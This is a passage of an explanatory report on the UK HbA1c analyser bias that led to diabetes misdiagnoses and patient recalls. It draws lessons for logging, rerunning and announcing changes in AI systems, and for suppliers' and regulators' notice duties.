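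- On 7 October, the company said it had tested its stored calibrator lots again and all had passed. It also gave more detailed instructions on maintenance.
- On 25 October, it named two causes. A needle guide in the analyser promoted carryover, and the values assigned to recent calibrator lots lay towards the upper limit of the permitted range, whereas earlier ones had lain towards the lower limit.

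The company issued a new calibrator in November. By then seven laboratories had complained, according to HSJ, a magazine for health service managers. Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells had identified about 1,500 people to retest, while at least four other NHS laboratories had decided they didn't need to retest anyone.

Two of those four later changed course. South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust had told HSJ that its quality control made retests unnecessary, but it later contacted people tested between 1 July and 22 November 2024. The trust says the delay occurred because it did not learn of the issue until April 2025, although its laboratory was on the 2024 list of complainants. Norfolk and Norwich had found no clinically significant change, but it later announced in its *Important Information* that it was preparing to call patients back because national guidance had changed.

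The regulator, the MHRA, issued its own notice on 22 July 2025, covering every Premier Hb9210. It warned that the bias might still be occurring in some laboratories and asked doctors to consider retesting people newly diagnosed since April 2024. The analyser's stated purpose had been to monitor people already known to have diabetes, and Trinity Biotech now agreed to add diagnosis to its instructions. Diagnosis requires greater accuracy, because a bias of 3 mmol/mol matters little when doctors are monitoring someone with known diabetes at around 70 but changes the diagnosis of someone at 46.

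In September 2025, BBC News' *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* reported that at least 55,000 people needed another test and that 16 hospital trusts had the analysers. Freeman gives an estimate of 50,000 to 55,000 people misdiagnosed, but the BBC's figure counts people who needed retests, many of whom will have had the right diagnosis.

NHS England had declined to name all the affected hospitals, so HSJ (2025) used accreditation certificates to work out which trusts had the analyser. NHS England then published a list of 18 trusts, according to Healthcare Management's *NHSE reveals 18 trusts with flawed diabetes tests*. Journalists could not have identified the hospitals using a remote AI model this way, because no certificates show which hospitals use which endpoint.

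The most detailed results come from Luton. In Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026), people who worked on the NHS review say that about three quarters of the 11,000 or more patients were eventually retested. In 45% of the retests, the result differed from the first by more than the method's tolerance. The diagnosis changed from diabetes to prediabetes for 21% of patients and from prediabetes to normal for another 21%. If those shares apply to everyone retested, about 3,500 people received a milder diagnosis.

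Some of these changes would have occurred even with a perfect analyser. A diagnosis of diabetes leads many people to eat differently or take medicine, which lowers the next result. People a hospital selects because they were just above a limit also tend to score lower the next time, since chance had pushed some of them over it.

NHS England told The Independent that the clinical risk was low (*Error means 55,000 patients require diabetes retests after potential misdiagnoses*). By late 2024, Bedfordshire Hospitals, the trust that runs the Luton laboratory, had found fewer than five cases of harm, all minor, with reviews still under way. But some people had taken drugs they didn't need, and Freeman points out that a diabetes diagnosis can raise insurance premiums and restrict a driving licence.

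### Why the checks passed

South Tees blames the supply of calibrator material, but Trinity Biotech told customers in October 2024 that the analyser worked within its specification if they followed the instructions, and it offered training. Both accounts could be right, because the company wrote in its third notice that some laboratories might notice the change in calibrator values when an analyser was not in optimum condition.

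A calibrator can stay within its specification and still shift patients' results. Suppose the specification allows an error of 3% in either direction. If earlier lots made results 2% too low and newer lots make them 2% too high, every lot passes, but results rise by about 4%. A patient whose true value is 47.5 used to get 46.6, in the prediabetes range, and now gets 48.5, in the diabetes range.

External quality assessment exposed this in some laboratories. According to Westgard QC, others compared their results with the average for laboratories using the same analyser instead of with values traceable to the international reference. A shared bias raises that average too, so the comparison doesn't reveal it.

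Carryover was harder to catch because it raises a patient's result only when the previous sample was higher, so a morning control could miss it. In its first notice, the manufacturer recommended running controls at the start and end of each run and after every 50th sample. If one control passes and the next fails, the laboratory needs to repeat at most 50 samples.

Very few laboratories tracked the average of their patients' results. The Westgard QC article says that doing so would have revealed the bias months earlier, but gives no figures for this.

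Several organisations also held part of the evidence, but none had a clear duty to stop the testing. Freeman lists poor communication between laboratories, the manufacturer, the regulator and the organisers of quality assessment. Few laboratories report faulty tests through the Yellow Card system, the MHRA's channel for such problems. In *The missing piece*, Marrington, Sinclair and MacKenzie (2026) add that the UK has no single source for assessing how its laboratories perform. In *Clinical quality in UK laboratory medicine*, Marrington, Freedman and colleagues (2026) found that the health service had carried out little of what an earlier report, also prompted by misdiagnoses, had recommended.

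### What the national figures can show

Diagnoses of type 2 diabetes in England rose by 10,000 in 2024, or 4% more than expected, according to NHS England figures reported by BBC News. A national rise of 4% is easy to overlook, but NHS England told The Independent that fewer than 10% of its laboratories were affected. If those laboratories served a tenth of patients and accounted for the whole excess, diagnoses in their areas would have been about 40% higher than expected.

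NHS England's *National Diabetes Audit (NDA) HbA1c Analyser Issue Detailed Analysis File* (2026), published in July, separates these areas from the rest. For each month from January 2024 to March 2025, it compares the number of new diagnoses of diabetes and prediabetes with the number in the same month a year earlier. It does this for GP practices served by affected laboratories and for a control group of other practices, nationally and within each region.

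Subtracting the control group's rise from that of the affected practices leaves the rise specific to them, as with the upgraded and unchanged X-ray machines. Comparing the same month in two years removes seasonal differences, and comparing practices within a region removes many local ones.

Freeman describes an earlier look at patient records, which found that diagnoses jumped around July and August 2024. The jump was associated with laboratories that used Trinity Biotech's analysers and not with those that used a competitor's.

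The design can estimate how many extra diagnoses occurred, but it can't identify which patients received them. It is also weaker for its last three months, because it compares January to March 2025 with January to March 2024, when at least one trust, in east London, already had unreliable results. If the number of diagnoses was too high in both years, the comparison shows no rise.

NHS England's *National Diabetes Audit* now carries a warning that analyser problems in 2024/25 may have produced higher results than expected. A developer who trains a model on GP records from that period would need the same warning, because some people labelled as diabetic did not have diabetes.

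### Choosing whom to recall

The east London trust is Barking, Havering and Redbridge University Hospitals, or BHRUT. Akinlade (2025), in *Standard Operational Procedure (SOP) for Primary Care for managing patients*, sets out how it decided whom to retest. The trust had dated the problem to two periods, January to March 2024 and August 2024 to January 2025. It could not work out what any individual's correct result should have been, so it looked for the people whose diagnosis was most likely to change. It invited people who met all of these conditions:

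- Their GP had recorded a new diagnosis of diabetes between 1 January 2024 and 13 March 2025.
- Their HbA1c in an affected period was between 48 and 55.
- They had not had another HbA1c test since 20 January 2025.

If the true value was 47, a result of 55 was 8 mmol/mol too high, and the trust presumably thought larger errors unlikely. In general, if a test reads too high by at most *b* and the decision threshold is *c*, only results from *c* up to *c* + *b* can be false positives. If it reads too low, the people to find are those with results just below the threshold.

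A laboratory that is unsure how large a bias was may have to recall more people. In the invented example from earlier, the cut-off for a blood value was 48 and a reagent lot added 2 to the results. If the laboratory knows that the bias was 2, it needs to recall only people with results between 48 and 50, which is 68 in every thousand. If the bias could have been as large as 3, it has to recall everyone with results between 48 and 51, or 92 in every thousand. Measuring some stored samples again to determine the bias may therefore take less work than the extra recalls.

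BHRUT's rule did not cover everyone who might have been harmed. It left out people with prediabetes, although half of the changed diagnoses at Luton went from prediabetes to normal. It also left out people with existing diabetes whose doctors had increased their treatment because of a high result. The trust asked GPs to review these treatment changes and sent them lists of patients who had results of 48 or more but no recorded diagnosis.

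A retest also has to be more reliable than the original test. BHRUT began inviting patients for retests in May 2025, while its laboratory was still using the same model of analyser, so a retest might have repeated the error. In August, after the regulator's notice, BHRUT (2025) told GPs not to diagnose diabetes from its HbA1c test alone until a new system arrived that autumn.

When a retest came back below 48, the GP reviewed the patient's history and told the patient the result. If the patient did not have diabetes, the GP replaced the diagnosis in the record with a code for a deleted error and a note explaining what had happened. The GP also had to tell the eye-screening service and the diabetes education programme, both of which had received the patient's name because of the diagnosis. Akinlade warns that wrongly deleting a diagnosis carries a high risk of harm, since a person who has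 diabetes could miss the care they need.

### Doing the same for an AI system

A team that runs an AI system can follow nearly the same procedure. Retesting is easier because a stored input, unlike a patient's blood sugar, stays the same between tests, so a rerun can show what the system would have produced at the time.

1. **Date the change.** It happened after the last check that passed and before the first that failed. The team should do this for each site and machine separately, because hospitals with the same HbA1c analyser had different affected periods.
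2. **Find the outputs that could flip.** For a score, these are the cases within the largest likely shift of the threshold. For text or an agent's action, no such range exists, and the team has to take every case that used the changed component.
3. **Rerun them on a version known to work.** Everything else should be as it was, including the prompt and settings. If the system gives varying answers, several runs will show which differences are ordinary.
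4. **Tell those affected.** Start with cases where somebody may have come to harm. The message should go to whoever acted on the output and, where it matters to them, to the person it was about.
5. **Correct the records.** Mark the old output as wrong without deleting it, and follow it into other systems that copied it.

In the invented warfarin example, a hospital checks a drug-interaction tool each week with 40 stored queries. The check passes on 3 March but fails on 10 March because company B has installed a faulty database. After company B restores the old database, the hospital reruns the 2,000 real queries it sent between the two checks, and 240 answers change. Of these changes, 140 make no difference to what the doctor saw, 60 remove a false warning and 40 add a real warning that was missing. The pharmacists first call the doctors of the 40 patients whose warnings were missing, then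 check whether any of the 60 false warnings kept a patient from a useful drug.

The suspect results can also be those from before the change. If company B had instead quietly repaired an old error, the answers since 3 March would be right and those from earlier months would need checking. A supplier that fixes a fault should therefore say when the fault began.

A rerun cannot correct an input that was wrong when the system stored it. If a sensor read too high, the team has to correct the readings before the rerun, as the laboratory could when the ISI in the INR formula was wrong. BHRUT had no such formula, so patients had to give blood again. The old version of a remote model may no longer be available, in which case people have to review the stored answers or compare them with another model's.

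The procedure depends on logs that the team must have kept from the start:

| Question after a change | What the logs need to contain |
|---|---|
| When did it begin? | The version of each component with every output, and dated results of test inputs |
| Which cases did it touch? | The machine, reagent lot or endpoint that handled each case |
| Could the decision flip? | The score and the threshold, as well as the yes or no |
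| What should the output have been? | Raw inputs, prompts, settings and full responses from tools |
| Who acted on it? | The recipient, the time and the action |
| Where did copies go? | Each record, register or training set that received the output |

Most of the version information can come from the dependency record. The logs also have to be kept long enough to recheck old results. In May 2025, BHRUT began retests for results dating back to January 2024, 16 months earlier. Keeping raw medical data that long takes up storage and increases privacy risk, so a hospital might keep full inputs only for systems whose errors could harm someone.

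### Who has to announce what

Several sets of rules require someone to announce a change or an error, but they apply to different parties. The table lists the main duties.

| Who | Main duty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers of medical devices and tests in the UK and EU | Send users a field safety notice when correcting a product already in use for safety reasons | Shifts that the manufacturer considers within specification |
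| Device manufacturers in the US | Report a correction or removal that reduces a health risk to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 10 working days | The same |
| Clinical laboratories in the US | Tell clients about changes that affect results; notify the doctor of errors and issue corrected reports | Software that uses the results |
| Laboratories accredited to ISO 15189 | Assess how faulty work affected results already released, and recall them if necessary | Software outside the laboratory |
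| Manufacturers of medical AI in the US | Seek FDA authorisation for significant changes, or follow a change plan that the FDA has already authorised | Other companies' changes to the inputs |
| Providers of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act | Monitor the system after release, correct faults and inform the organisations that use it | Systems that the Act does not class as high-risk |

The US rules for laboratories, known as CLIA, come closest to what an AI system needs. A laboratory that finds an error in a report must keep both the original and the corrected version, so anyone can later see what the doctor knew at the time.

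The FDA's change plans let a manufacturer describe future modifications and the tests each must pass, which makes planned updates to a model more orderly. Such a plan would not have helped in the breast-screening case, because the X-ray company made the change without the AI company's involvement. The AI company would have had to catch the problem through its own monitoring.

Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools, services or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A provider could use that agreement to demand notice of changes, but the Act sets no notice period and exempts most free, open-source tools. It also requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, a minimum that would have been too short for BHRUT's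 recall.

The high-risk duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices in late 2026. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed regulating such AI mainly through medical device law. Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. These providers must keep technical documentation up to date for companies that build on their models, but updating documentation is not the same as warning each customer before a change.

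For most remote models, the contract matters more than the law. Providers' terms usually cover a model's retirement. Anthropic's published policy, for example, has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Such promises give customers time to test a successor, but don't cover changes to the software or hardware that runs the current model. Providers have also declined to confirm specific changes that outside monitoring suggested.

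Ordinary software tools fall outside nearly all of these rules, even when a hospital relies on them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 AI scribes are in use in the NHS. None is regulated as a medical device. Healthwatch England, a patients' organisation, found that scribes had got drugs and diagnoses wrong. If a supplier replaces the speech model in such a product and it starts to confuse two drugs, the rules on field safety notices do not apply. The hospital would have to rely on its contract or notice the errors itself.

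The gap is wider for agents. The company behind a currency converter, search service or public MCP server may not know that a hospital's agent uses it, and often has no contract with the hospital.

### What a useful notice contains

Laboratories offer good models for such announcements. In February 2023, North Bristol NHS Trust (2023) wrote to doctors five days before it changed its HbA1c method. The trust gave the date, confirmed that the unit would stay the same, and warned that results would fall by about 2–3 mmol/mol. It also advised doctors to check where the laboratory had analysed the sample if they saw an unexpected change.

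The letter calls this shift clinically insignificant. That is fair for most patients, but someone whose result would have been 49 now gets 46 or 47 and no longer counts as diabetic. A better notice would mention patients near a threshold.

The estimated size of a shift can also be wrong. Awanui Labs' *HbA1C* describes how a New Zealand laboratory company changed its method on 31 March 2025 after comparing the old and new methods. The company expected slightly higher results, but GPs reported a larger rise. Even with an announcement, the company still needed a way to hear from doctors.

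A notice about a fault needs different details. Trinity Biotech (2026) issued one in August 2026 for a kit that measures oxalate, a substance involved in kidney stones. The company lists the affected lot numbers, warns that high values may read too low, offers replacements, and says the search for the cause has begun. On the day the notice arrives, a customer can check the lot number on the shelf and look for patients whose oxalate might have been high.

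An equivalent notice for an AI tool would include the version, the exact time of the change, the fields or defaults that differ, the likely direction of any error and the date any fault began. The supplier should also keep the old version available for a while. Vague notes such as "improved performance" don't help anyone decide which outputs to rerun.

*Ensuring robust assay performance in laboratory medicine*, a joint statement by the UK professional body LabMed and two other organisations, argues that purchasing contracts should define how suppliers monitor performance, report problems and correct them. Experts writing for Westgard QC also want contracts to set limits on error, so that buyers and suppliers don't have to argue over what counts as poor performance. Two UK quality-assessment schemes now use a limit of 5% for HbA1c, which is 2.4 mmol/mol at the diabetes threshold.

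### ADLM's proposals and the case against more notices

The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a professional body based in the US, made proposals in 2026 for extending laboratory oversight to AI. ADLM's *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight* covers tools that use laboratory data for prediction or classification, and leaves generative AI aside. It recognises that a model can get worse without changing, because the instruments that supply its data have changed. Its main recommendations are:

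- Congress should update CLIA so that it explicitly covers AI.
- Federal agencies should work with professional societies on standards for validating AI tools, and should make clear what laboratories, developers and hospitals are each responsible for.
- Agencies should support efforts to make results from different laboratories comparable.
- Organisations that use AI should monitor it continuously, as laboratories monitor their tests.
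- Developers should give laboratories the data and technical access they need to check a tool for themselves.

A longer policy report, ADLM's *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, also calls for external quality assessment of AI and for funding to pay for it. It describes hospitals in which the IT department, researchers, individual clinics and vendors each run some AI tools and nobody oversees them all. ADLM proposes giving laboratories a central role. It has an interest in this proposal because it is the laboratory profession's own association, and the HbA1c case shows that accredited laboratories can miss a bias for months.

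The position statement does not call for a duty to announce changes. Access for independent checks would help a laboratory that already suspects a problem, but other laboratories would still not know when to look. And because CLIA regulates laboratories, an update to it would not easily cover a scribe in a GP's surgery or the company that hosts a remote model.

Heavier duties could have drawbacks, though. ADLM wants rules to match the risk and build on existing systems, because it fears that duplicate oversight would stifle innovation. LabMed and its partners ask the UK's regulator and accreditation body to align their reporting requirements, partly to reduce the burden on laboratories. If few laboratories use the Yellow Card system now, adding another form is unlikely to help.

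Too many notices can also hide the important ones. A hospital with 100 software components that each change once a week would receive 5,200 notices a year, most of them about things it doesn't use. A compulsory waiting period would do direct harm when the change fixes a security hole, such as the one that let a database tool alter read-only data. A supplier of a general tool can't know which small changes will matter to which customers. Trinity Biotech's calibrators met the company's own specification, so a rule requiring notice only of changes outside the specification would not have covered them.

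A lighter duty would avoid much of this. Suppliers could include in every response an identifier that changes whenever the model, data, settings or serving software change. The customer's program could record it and run the stored tests when it changes, without anyone having to read a notice. Suppliers would notify customers in advance only of changes to units, defaults or the meaning of a field, and afterwards of any fault that had produced wrong results. Providers that update many servers gradually would have several identifiers in use at once, and might object to this, but customers would at least know which server had answered them.
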